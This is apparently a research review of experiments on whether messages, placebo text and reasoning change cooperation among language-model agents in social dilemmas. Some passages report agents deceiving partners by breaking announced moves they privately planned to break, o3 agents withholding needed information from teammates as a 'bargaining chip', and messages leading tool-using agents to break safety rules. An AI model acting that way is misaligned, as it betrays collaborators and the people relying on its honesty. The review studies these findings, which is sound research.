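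This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of messages. In the river version, every Claude 3 Opus group in the communication condition collapsed in the first month, before the agents had exchanged any messages, while the silent groups lasted 3.8 months on average. Neither writing nor reading messages can explain that difference. It may be due to chance, or to the rules, which tell agents in advance that they will be able to negotiate.

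### A line of reasoning without a message

GovSim also includes an experiment that adds a thought but no message. It uses "universalization," the idea in moral philosophy that one should judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. The program filled in the sustainable amount as that limit.

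Across the models tested, the sentence extended survival by 4 months on average and raised efficiency, the total catch as a share of the possible maximum, by 24 points. These gains are far larger than the losses when groups stopped communicating, but the two experiments used different sets of models, with three in common. The table averages each model's results over the three versions of the game.

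| Model | No discussion | Discussion | Discussion plus the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% overuse, 6.1 months | 11%, 9.3 months | 0.4%, 12 months |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41%, 5.9 months | 16%, 6.6 months | 5%, 11.5 months |
| Qwen-110B | 35%, 5.9 months | 47%, 4.5 months | 1%, 12 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56%, 5.6 months | 21%, 6.9 months | Not tested |

For GPT-4o, discussion and the added sentence extended survival by similar amounts. For the other two models, the sentence helped much more. But Piatti and colleagues seem to have added it only to groups that could also talk, so the results don't show whether it could replace discussion.

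The sentence also reveals the safe limit. When asked for that limit in the pasture version, Qwen-110B got it right only about 15% of the time, so the sentence supplied information it usually could not work out. GPT-4o, by contrast, calculated the limit correctly in all 150 fishery test problems, but when asked simply how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 53% of the time. For GPT-4o, the sentence probably worked by prompting a calculation the model could already do, although a model might also read a stated limit as a recommendation. A discussion about quotas could have the same effect on the agents who write it.

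Qwen-110B overused the resource more when it could talk, which is evidence against the idea that any writing helps. Its messages in the pasture and river versions mostly shared information, and no more than 30% of them negotiated, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the benefit depends on what an agent writes, but the evidence is weak because each version had only five runs and a language model classified the messages.

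### Reasoning that lowers cooperation

Adding reasoning by means other than messages often lowers cooperation in social dilemmas. This suggests that messages don't raise cooperation merely by making models reason more.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game with three other players. Each player either kept 100 points or contributed them all, and the program doubled the pool. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps before choosing, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. The prompt did not tell the model to maximise its own points, but in one example its fifth step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

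They also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. One member of each pair reasons at length before answering.

| Without extended reasoning → with it | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

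The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, while the other pairs also differ in training. It also shows by far the smallest drop in cooperation among the three pairs that started with high cooperation. All these models are now well behind the best ones, but the GPT-4o experiment shows that adding reasoning can sharply reduce cooperation when nothing else about the model changes.

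The payoffs help to explain why reasoning had such different effects here and in GovSim. In a one-shot public goods game, a model that correctly works out its own best move will keep its points. In GovSim, agents aim for long-run income and earn nothing once the lake collapses, so careful reasoning favours restraint. In the Stag Hunt, reasoning about the payoffs can support either equilibrium. Extra reasoning alone therefore cannot explain why messages raise cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. For that explanation to work, messages must make models reason about something other than their individual payoffs.

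There is some evidence that writing a message works as an extra reasoning step. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a 2026 study of agents' private reasoning, reports that agents without messages mostly compared payoffs, while agents with messages reasoned about reassurance, credibility and the danger of betraying an established pattern. But the agents with messages received them as well as sending them, so the difference could have come from reading messages, writing them, or both.

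Results from repeated games are less uniform. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a 15-round public goods game among seven agents who could not communicate. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and could join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and their agents never gave 5 or less. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave 5 or less 69% of the time. It chose the group with sanctions in only 28% of cases, so its low contributions may be partly due to the lack of sanctions.

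Within a single model, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. On average, o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for high effort comes from one run, in which agents made large contributions 66% of the time and gave 5 tokens or less 30% of the time.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict of interest. Ten agents needed information from each other to complete tasks, lost nothing by sharing it, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 agents completed 17% as many tasks as a program following the best policy, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across eight models, general capability was almost unrelated to performance (r = 0.16).

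To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one half of the exchange at a time. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it could manage the tasks. When the program made the requests and the agents answered them, o3 reached only 15%, because its agents withheld information. About 39% of their private thoughts contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, and in one an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, produced no such thoughts. The study compares models rather than amounts of reasoning, but it shows that long deliberation can lead a model to treat a task as a conflict when the payoffs create none.

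Writing more messages did not prevent this. Based on the reported averages, o3 groups sent roughly 1,000 messages per run and Gemini 2.5 Pro groups about 500, but the o3 groups completed about a fifth as many tasks.

### Whether agents keep to their own words

The commitment explanation has some support outside games. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports an experiment on 22 open-weight models in which researchers changed a model's one-word answer to one question and measured the effect on its next answer. The earlier answer influenced the next one, but on some questions it made a consistent answer less likely. This happened on more of the questions in models trained to follow instructions.

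Results from games suggest that a model's earlier statement often has only a weak effect on its later choice. In a second experiment, Li and Shirado left GPT-4o's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%, even though the model had nearly always written in its first answer that it would contribute. However, the request invited the model to change its mind, which an ordinary action prompt does not.

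In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models in six repeated games. Agents wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then chose a move. When agents broke their announcements, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. Where deception was most common, this was true of over 90% of cases. Writing the public promise evidently did not stop them. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. However, every agent had already written a plan it could stay consistent with, so a promise might have more effect on the move if agents wrote no plan first.

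A message may also record a choice that the model has already made. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked how likely each of four actions was as a model's reasoning progressed. In the median case, the model had settled on its action about halfway through. If an agent settles on cooperation before it starts a message, its message and move will match even though the message had no influence, so a match is poor evidence that writing the message committed the agent to its move.

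### From zero to three rounds of talk

If each additional message gave a model another useful reasoning step, cooperation should keep rising with the amount of talk. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of talk in a guessing game. Each of 24 players chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. Tied players each received the full prize, so everyone would win if all chose the same number. Wu and colleagues therefore treated lower variance among their numbers as a sign of cooperation.

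Players had zero, one, two or three rounds of discussion before choosing. They spoke in turn and could see everything said so far. Without discussion, a run takes 24 model calls, one for each choice. Each round adds another 24, so a run with three rounds takes 96 calls, and each player sees 72 statements before choosing. Adding rounds therefore increases the amount a model writes, the amount it reads and the chance to reach an agreement, all at the same time.

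The variance in players' choices fell with more rounds of discussion for GPT-4, but for Claude 3 Sonnet it fell sharply after one round and then rose through the third. Wu and colleagues found that Claude's players discussed abstract strategies without settling on a number, so some chose 66 and others 33. GPT-3.5 players did not clearly improve with discussion, and their choices were sometimes more scattered. More model calls were therefore not enough, and agreeing on a specific number seems to have mattered more. However, variance is an imperfect measure of cooperation because it is also low when players reach the same answer independently.

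A second experiment, on price setting, comes closer to separating private writing from talk. Two firms set prices over hundreds of rounds. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 8. Each firm normally wrote out a strategy privately before setting a price, and appears to have kept doing so when the firms could not talk. Silent firms settled at about 7, while firms that could talk came close to 8. When the program ended the conversation after 400 rounds, prices over the next 200 rounds settled between 7 and 8. Private planning may therefore have been enough for some cooperation, but the firms needed to keep talking to get close to 8. However, planning one's own prices differs from writing a proposal to a rival, and ending the conversation stopped firms from reading messages as well as writing them.

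### Writing a message and sending nothing

A private-note control would separate writing from reading. Agents receive the usual communication prompt and write a message, but the program delivers nothing. Each agent's own text has to stay in its context when it moves. Comparing three conditions then splits the total effect:

effect of writing = cooperation with undelivered messages − cooperation without messages

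effect of delivery = cooperation with delivered messages − cooperation with undelivered messages

Suppose agents cooperate 40% of the time without messages and 80% with them. If they also cooperate 80% of the time when they write messages that are never delivered, writing is enough to explain the rise. If they cooperate 40% of the time, writing has no effect by itself. The rate could also fall to 30%, which is plausible in a one-shot dilemma given Li and Shirado's results. Delivery would then add 50 points, and the usual comparison with silence, which shows a 40-point rise, would understate its effect.

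The experimenter must also decide whether to tell the agents that nobody will read the note. If they know this, they may write something quite different from a message, such as a plan to defect. If they believe that the program will deliver the note, the text should resemble a real message, but they may also expect the other player to respond to it. Running both versions would show how much cooperation depends on the agents believing they have an audience. Comparing notes in which the agent only works out what both players would gain with notes in which it only states its next move would help to distinguish the effect of reasoning about the joint outcome from that of commitment.

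No published study appears to have had language models write messages in a cooperation game and then withheld them, although Ismayilov and Potters did something similar with people's written promises. The nearest equivalent with language models is *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which tested whether messages lead tool-using agents to break safety rules. In teams of four, on tasks that an agent could complete properly without help, delivering the real message raised violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with hiding it, and by 16.4 points compared with delivering a placebo in the same format. Most of the effect therefore came from the message's content, and about 4 points came from the presence of a message. But the agent that acted was reading other agents' messages, so the experiment doesn't measure how writing a message affects its author.

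*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies similar controls to agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. It separates the effect of receiving any message from the value of its content and of having a second agent produce it. Overall results were sometimes similar even though the component effects worked in opposite directions. The same could happen in a cooperation game if writing messages made agents more selfish while reading them made agents more trusting. Lorè and colleagues used replay to rescore 38,400 decisions under seven message conditions. Replay can test an agent's own message separately from its partner's, but only one decision at a time.

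## Replacing the partner's message with unrelated text

Lorè and colleagues replaced partners' messages with unrelated text for four language models, and also tried changing only the named author of a text. They took the decisions for this test from a large set of ordinary matches. They mainly measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next (the switching rate), rather than how often it cooperated.

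### Steadier play and more cooperation

The four models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). All four are small and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two other games, and A was always the cooperative move.

In Snowdrift, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 1, so each player's best move is the opposite of the other's. In Harmony, cooperating is always the better move, because a player who cooperates gets 5 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 0 against a defector.

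Each game had six framings, which described it as a neutral interaction or as dealings between rival firms, companies negotiating environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. Four models, four games and six framings make 96 combinations. Each combination had 100 matches in each of the two conditions, for a total of 19,200 matches.

Messages cut the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. The fall was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations, but switching rose significantly in five others, all about friends or colleagues. The agents mostly settled on A, the cooperative action. The share of rounds in which both played A rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, including from 42% to 72% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 56% to 83% in the Stag Hunt.

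The averages combine models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Switching rate, all four games | Cooperation rate, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation rate, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94% → 11% | 44% → 91% | 48% → 92% |
| Granite | 92% → 18% | 48% → 76% | 57% → 86% |
| Gemma | 32% → 17% | 72% → 82% | 91% → 92% |
| Falcon | 37% → 29% | 70% → 80% | 87% → 86% |

Qwen and Granite account for about four fifths of the average rise in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and for nearly all of it in the Stag Hunt. These two models also behaved the most strangely without messages.

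### A baseline of alternating moves

In the no-message condition, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their move in every round, alternating between A and B until the match ended. Random play can't explain this, because an agent that picks A with probability p in each round, independently of earlier rounds, changes its move with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

Strategy doesn't explain the alternation either. In Harmony, B always earns less than A, but 99.3% of Qwen agents alternated throughout. In Snowdrift, 88% of the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly played A together in one round and B together in the next, which earns each agent an average of only 1.5 per round. If they had taken turns defecting, each would have earned 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, averaging 3, the same as constant cooperation. Nor were the agents copying each other's last move, since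 two agents that did so after both starting with A would keep playing A.

Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency not to repeat the last output would fit the pattern. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports a related bias in language models, which alternate too often when asked for random coin flips. The rate depends on formatting. Llama 3 changed sides 65% of the time when spaces separated the flips and 38% of the time without them, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

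Formatting also differs between the two conditions of the game experiment. Without messages, an agent's next move continues a list of single letters, whereas with messages, sentences separate the letters. This could break the pattern whatever the sentences say. Lorè and colleagues did not vary how the prompt presents earlier rounds, so they could not test this.

An agent that alternates for ten rounds cooperates in exactly five of them, whatever the payoffs. Anything that stops the alternation and leaves the agent choosing A will roughly double its cooperation rate. Part of the large gain in Qwen and Granite may therefore come from ending the alternation rather than from any new trust in the partner.

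If an agent stops alternating and settles on A rather than B, that doesn't show that the messages steered it toward cooperation. A was the cooperative move in every game and always came first in the list of options, and the experiment never swapped the labels, so a general preference for the first option would also look like cooperation. Falcon and Gemma, which alternated much less, provide a more ordinary baseline. Their cooperation rates rose by about 10 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hardly changed in the Stag Hunt, where they were already high.

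### Seven versions of one prompt

To find out what the messages contributed, Lorè and colleagues took 20 matches with messages from each of the 96 combinations and replayed every decision. They built seven versions of each prompt, changing only the text just before the request for a move.

| Condition | Text before the request for a move |
|---|---|
| Partner's message | The partner's real message, shown as the partner's |
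| Own text as partner's | The agent's own message, shown as the partner's |
| Partner's text as own | The partner's message, shown as one the agent sent earlier |
| Own message | The agent's own message, shown as its own |
| Plain dummy text | Unrelated text, introduced as extra and unrelated |
| Partner's dummy text | The same unrelated text, shown as the partner's message |
| No message | Nothing |

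The dummy text was always "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides."

In each case, the program recorded the probabilities that the model gave to A and B as its next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. Recording probabilities avoids the noise that sampling would add to a replay. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measured that noise in Werewolf, a game in which players vote to eliminate hidden opponents. Replaying the same text changed the target of 14% to 16% of votes. Without a same-text control, a researcher might have attributed those changes to the wording.

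### Splitting expected switching in two

Suppose a model chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next. If the program samples the two moves independently, they differ when the first is A and the second B, or the reverse:

expected switching = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The same quantity can be written as

expected switching = (q − p)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)].

The first term, probability drift, measures how far the model's preference moves between the two rounds. The part in square brackets, action uncertainty, is high when the model is unsure of its move within each round.

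For example, let p be 0.9 and q be 0.6. Expected switching is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Drift contributes 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty contributes 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If a message kept q at 0.9, drift would fall to 0 and uncertainty to 0.18. The message would reduce expected switching by 24 percentage points, 9 through drift and 15 through uncertainty.

The split shows how much of a model's switching comes from drift and how much from uncertainty. If a model chooses A with probability 1 in one round and B with probability 1 in the next, its expected switching rate is 100%, all of it from drift. The expected rate is 50%, all of it from uncertainty, for a model that is equally likely to choose A or B in both rounds.

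The measure doesn't depend on which move an agent prefers. Cooperation probabilities of 0.1 in each round also give 0.18, so a message that settles an agent on defection gets the same score as one that settles it on cooperation. The published replay results include only expected switching, so they don't show whether dummy text makes agents more cooperative.

### What each version did

The table gives the reduction in expected switching compared with the no-message version, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean steadier choices.

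| Condition | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Own text as partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partner's text as own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Own message | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Plain dummy text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Partner's dummy text | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

For Qwen, four trivial facts produced more than half the effect of a real message. Almost all of their effect, 6.44 of 7.39 points, came from lower uncertainty about which move to make. The real message reduced uncertainty by 8.72 points and drift, the movement of Qwen's preference between rounds, by 4.22. For Falcon, dummy text and real messages had nearly the same effect.

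These figures alone suggest that content adds a little in Qwen and nothing in Falcon, but they depend on how the program introduces the dummy text. When the program presented the same text as a message from the partner, expected switching rose in all four models. In Qwen, this change alone turned the estimated effect of content from a gain of 7.39 points into a loss of 8.19.

A likely reason is that nonsense from a partner makes the agent less sure what to do. If a partner that has been sending messages about the game remarks that squares have four sides, the agent could reasonably conclude that the partner is confused, is not paying attention or has stopped trying to coordinate. However, the introduction to the plain version called the text unrelated, which gave the model a reason to disregard it, and the partner's version had no such label. Some of the difference may come from that label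 rather than from naming the partner as the source.

Placebo messages themselves affect cooperation, so the estimated effect of content depends heavily on which placebo a researcher picks. With Qwen, cooperation was about 5.5 points higher with real messages than with plain dummy text, and 21 points higher than with dummy text from the partner. The smaller figure compares texts that differ in both content and source. The larger one holds the source constant, but it includes the drop in cooperation caused by the nonsense.

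Deleting the partner's message changed expected switching by less than one point in either Gemma or Granite. Replacing it with dummy text raised expected switching by about 6 points in Gemma and 10 in Granite. A researcher who compared only real messages with dummy text would have wrongly concluded that messages made both models steadier.

Naming the partner as the author had no consistent effect. In Qwen, it made relevant text more effective and irrelevant text harmful. The partner's real message raised cooperation by 12.94 points under the partner's name but by only 4.38 when the prompt presented it as Qwen's own. Qwen's own text worked just as well under the partner's name, so the actual author made almost no difference. That may be because both agents ran on the same model with the same instructions and probably wrote similar messages.

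These conditions also give some evidence on whether agents become committed to their own words. Seeing its own message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 4.73 points. The reduction was 1.59 points in Falcon and close to zero in the other two models. Qwen may therefore have been partly keeping to what it had written, but the same words had nearly three times the effect when they appeared to come from its partner. Replay shows a model a finished message, so it can't measure any effect of writing it.

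### Why Granite's effect vanished

During actual play, messages reduced Granite's switching rate by 73.5 points. In replay, the partner's message had no clear effect on that rate. For Qwen, the effect was also much larger in play (83.2 points) than in replay (12.94 points).

The two measurements are compatible because they remove different amounts of communication. Agents in the no-message condition in play never exchange messages, while replay deletes only the latest message from a match in which they had been exchanging messages since the first round. The earlier conversation is still in the prompt, along with a record of mostly steady moves, and this may be enough to keep an agent playing the same way. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's effect in play depends on this accumulated history, on the agent's own earlier messages, or on both.

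For the same reason, replay can't show whether messages affect play merely by interrupting a run of single letters. If the interruptions stop the alternation, deleting only the latest one would not bring it back, because the earlier ones would remain. A better test would be to play whole matches in which agents receive dummy text from the first round, which the study did not do.

Granite's near-zero average also doesn't mean it ignored the messages. In a second replay experiment, Lorè and colleagues combined two fixed messages with two versions of the partner's last move. One message stated an intention to pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome", and the other an intention to prioritise the sender's own score. The agent's own last move was always A.

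Compared with the mutual-benefit message, the selfish message raised Granite's expected switching by 19.9 points if the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by 12.7 points if the partner had just defected. Gemma showed the same pattern, with a rise of 11.9 points after cooperation and a fall of 24.3 after defection. Falcon's expected switching rose by 39.8 points after cooperation and changed little after defection. Qwen's changed by only about 3 points in each direction.

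A plausible reading is that an announcement steadies these models when it fits what the partner has just done and unsettles them when it doesn't. These two effects can cancel out when averaged over many histories. The measure may also understate the influence of messages because an agent that adjusts its plans as the messages change would be expected to drift, and so can score as unsteady. In the first replay experiment, the partner's real message made Gemma and Granite surer of each move but increased their drift enough to offset this.

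### Removing part of a message's effect inside the model

A third experiment did change how whole matches went. A language model converts its prompt into long lists of numbers and updates them in a series of layers before it predicts the next token. At a given layer, Lorè and colleagues averaged these numbers after the mutual-benefit message and again after the selfish one. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and the program can remove the part of the model's numbers that lies along it.

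The program removed the component whenever an agent chose a move in new Prisoner's Dilemma matches, but not when it wrote messages. Qwen and Falcon both have 28 layers. Removing the component at any tested layer up to layer 18 did not significantly increase switching in either model. Removing it at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen still gave each move it chose a probability close to 1, so it was alternating again rather than choosing at random.

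This is some evidence against the idea that a sentence between two letters is enough to stop the alternation. The agents in these matches still exchanged messages, but Qwen went back to alternating when the program removed a component related to the messages' content. The experiment did not also remove random directions of the same kind during play, so the cause could be a general disturbance of a sensitive layer. The two messages also favour different moves, so the direction may represent a preference for A over B as much as anything about mutual benefit. Each layer had only 60 pairs of matches, all in one game.

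### Placebo messages outside games

Newer and larger models also react to placebos. *SwarmSafe-Delta*, the study of tool-using agents and safety rules, included Claude Sonnet 5 and three open-weight models, two of them with about 80 and 120 billion parameters. In teams of four, agents completed 56% of harmless tasks when the program hid the upstream message, 66% when it delivered a neutral placebo and 97% when it delivered the real message. The placebo moved behaviour in the same direction as the real message, whereas the partner's dummy text moved Qwen's behaviour in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore can't assume which way a placebo will bias a comparison.

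That study also tested several neutral vocabularies and got about the same result with each, while the replay experiment used only one dummy text. Changing the sender's label altered the agent's action in 60 of 959 cases (6%). Rerunning identical prompts altered 7% of actions in a smaller sample, so the label had no apparent effect on individual decisions beyond sampling noise.

Another placebo is a real message written for a different occasion. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model write background knowledge for a multiple-choice question and a second model read it before answering. As a control, they gave the second model a message written for another question. Unlike four facts about colours and shapes, this message keeps the style and purpose of a genuine one while removing its relevance.

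Across seven combinations of models and question sets, the mismatched message changed between 4% and 30% of answers. Rerunning the unaltered prompt changed none, because the models always chose the most likely token. On the two easier question sets, the mismatched message changed 29% to 30% of answers for a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters and 4% to 9% for one with 8 billion, but on a harder set it changed 20% of the larger receiver's answers.

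Real messages changed more answers than mismatched ones in all seven combinations and led to more correct answers in six. In the exception, which used the smallest models and 299 science questions, the receiver answered 110 correctly alone, 126 with the real message and 130 with a mismatched one. A reader who compared the real message only with silence would have attributed the 16 extra correct answers to the background knowledge, although irrelevant text added 20.

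In question answering, a message about another question is usually useless, but in a repeated cooperation game, a proposal to cooperate taken from another match would still make sense because agents often write much the same thing from one match to the next. Such a message would preserve the general appeal to cooperate but remove any information about what this particular partner intends to do. Dummy text removes both, and when it appears under the partner's name, it also suggests that something has gone wrong.

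## Replacing messages with numbers and random sequences

Unrelated sentences are an imperfect placebo because they still mean something, and Lorè and colleagues tested them only on single decisions from finished matches. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi and colleagues had agents play whole games using strings of numbers instead of words. The agents wrote the numbers in some conditions, and a random number generator produced them in others. The study mainly tested whether agents would develop a numerical code, but these conditions also control for message content.

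### Games, personalities and types of message

The agents played four games. The table gives a player's own payoff, except in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it gives penalties that agents are prompted to minimise.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (penalties) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
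| Harmony | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

This Stag Hunt is riskier than the one Lorè and colleagues used. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than two thirds likely to do the same, compared with one third in their version.

The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model played only against itself. Each agent had one line in its prompt describing the agent as either cooperative or selfish, so there were cooperative, selfish and mixed pairs. Neither agent knew the other's personality.

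Agents either exchanged no messages, wrote in ordinary English, or saw strings of ten numbers from one of three sources:

- **Instructed numbers:** the prompt asks each agent to send the other a message made up only of numbers.
- **Purposeless numbers:** the prompt asks each agent for a random sequence and says nothing about a message.
- **Injected numbers:** the program generates random sequences and shows them as the agents' messages.

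Each kind of number came in a decimal and a hexadecimal version (base 16, with the letters A to F as extra digits), so there were eight conditions. For each condition and type of pair, Buscemi and colleagues ran 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games, which comes to 1,680 games for each combination of model and game, and 26,880 overall.

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt says that only the penalty from the final round will apply. Moves in the first nine rounds therefore carry no penalty and commit the agents to nothing, so they are themselves a form of cheap talk. Agents that exchange no messages can still signal their intentions through these moves, so the no-message condition allows more communication than it does in the one-shot games. The cooperation rates for the ten-round games are from the final round.

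### What each comparison changes

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Silence → injected numbers | The prompt shows meaningless numbers as the players' messages |
| Injected → purposeless numbers | The agents write the numbers themselves |
| Purposeless → instructed numbers | The request describes a message to the other player and tells the agent to stay in character |
| Instructed numbers → English | Words replace numbers, and the request tells agents to be convincing and treat the scenario as real |
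| Silence → English | All of the above, except that the text is no longer numerical |

The comparison between silence and injected numbers is the best controlled. Both conditions use the same template, without the request for a message, and no agent writes anything before its move. Any difference in cooperation must therefore come from showing the numbers and attributing them to the players. The agent also sees a sequence under its own name that it never wrote, which may affect its move too.

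The usual test of cheap talk, comparing silence with English messages, isolates the effect of the messages much less well, because requesting an English message changes the framing as well as opening a channel. The printed template has optional blocks for requesting a message and for requesting a move, but it doesn't show whether the message request remains in the prompt when the agent chooses its move. If it does, the instructions to "be convincing" and "stay in character" could affect the move directly. Otherwise, they can affect it only through the messages.

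Numbers that agents write themselves carry some content. In one-shot Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the most common exchange of instructed decimal numbers was ten 3s from the cooperative agent and ten 5s in reply. A player gets 3 if both cooperate and 5 for defecting alone, so the exchange looks like a proposal and a refusal. Purposeless numbers looked much more random but were still less evenly spread than the generator's output. Only injecting numbers removes the content completely.

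### Effects on cooperation

Buscemi and colleagues tested 13 differences between conditions. The table gives ten of them. Cooperation rates are in per cent, and differences are in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Model, game and pair | Condition | Compared with | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-shot games** | | | |
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | English: 14 | Silence: 0 | +14 (8 to 21) |
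| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, mixed | Instructed decimal: 34 | Silence: 49 | −15 (−23 to −8) |
| GPT-4o, Stag Hunt, mixed | English: 35 | Silence: 52 | −17 (−26 to −8) |
| Mistral, Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative | Injected: 59 | Six other conditions: 95 | −36 (−40 to −32) |
| DeepSeek, Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | English: 33 | Seven other conditions: 74 | −41 (−51 to −31) |
| DeepSeek, Stag Hunt, mixed | English: 37 | Seven other conditions: 88 | −51 (−59 to −42) |
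| Haiku, Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | Instructed decimal: 53 | English: 2 | +51 (41 to 60) |
| **Ten-round games, final round** | | | |
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, mixed | English: 53 | Six numerical conditions: 19 | +33 (20 to 47) |
| DeepSeek, Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | English: 18 | Six numerical conditions: 96 | −79 (−90 to −65) |
| Haiku, Snowdrift, mixed | Injected: 33 | English and instructed decimal: 8 | +25 (15 to 35) |

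Only four of the 13 tests compare a condition with silence alone. All four are one-shot games with GPT-4o, and in three of them the messages lowered cooperation. Buscemi and colleagues tested patterns they had highlighted in their text, so the 13 results are not a random sample. They corrected for 13 tests, although the full design allows 2,688 pairwise comparisons. This matters little for the largest differences, but it makes the smaller GPT-4o effects less certain.

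Meaningless text can have a large effect on cooperation. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 61% of the time with injected decimal numbers and 57% with hexadecimal ones. They cooperated at least 85% of the time in every other condition, including silence, so the injected numbers lowered cooperation by at least 24 points compared with no messages. Using injected numbers as the baseline would therefore exaggerate the benefit of ordinary messages, much as the partner's dummy text did in the replay experiment.

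Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warned that neural networks that learn to play games by trial and error are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so removing or blanking a message can disrupt play even if the message carried no useful information. Random digits in place of a message may have affected Mistral in a similar way. But cooperation stayed high with purposeless numbers, which also look random to a reader. The two conditions differ in who produced the numbers, in the extra call and in how regular the numbers are, so the cause remains unclear.

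DeepSeek's results go against the usual claim that cheap talk raises cooperation. Selfish pairs cooperated much less when they exchanged English messages, though the 74% in the table averages silence and all six numerical conditions, so the effect compared with silence alone could be larger or smaller. The Stag Hunt result is easier to interpret because mixed DeepSeek pairs cooperated more than 81% of the time in every condition except English. English therefore lowered their cooperation by at least 44 points compared with silence.

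A fall like this can mean that the messages worked. If a selfish agent announces that it will hunt hare and its cooperative partner believes this, the partner's best reply is to hunt hare too. In one mixed Prisoner's Dilemma pair, the cooperative GPT-4o agent proposed mutual cooperation, the selfish one announced that it would defect, and both did as they had said. A study that counts only increases in cooperation as evidence of communication would miss honest messages like these.

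Buscemi and colleagues report a different pattern for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the ten-round games, it cooperated more with any kind of message than in silence, and injected numbers tended to raise cooperation more than English or instructed numbers did. If this pattern is real, Haiku needed no content from its partner to become more cooperative. But they give no interval for the comparison with silence, and each pair type had only 20 games per condition, or 40 final moves. If cooperation is near 50% and moves are independent, chance could easily produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between two such conditions. The difference in the table is larger, but it compares injected numbers with other messages, not with silence.

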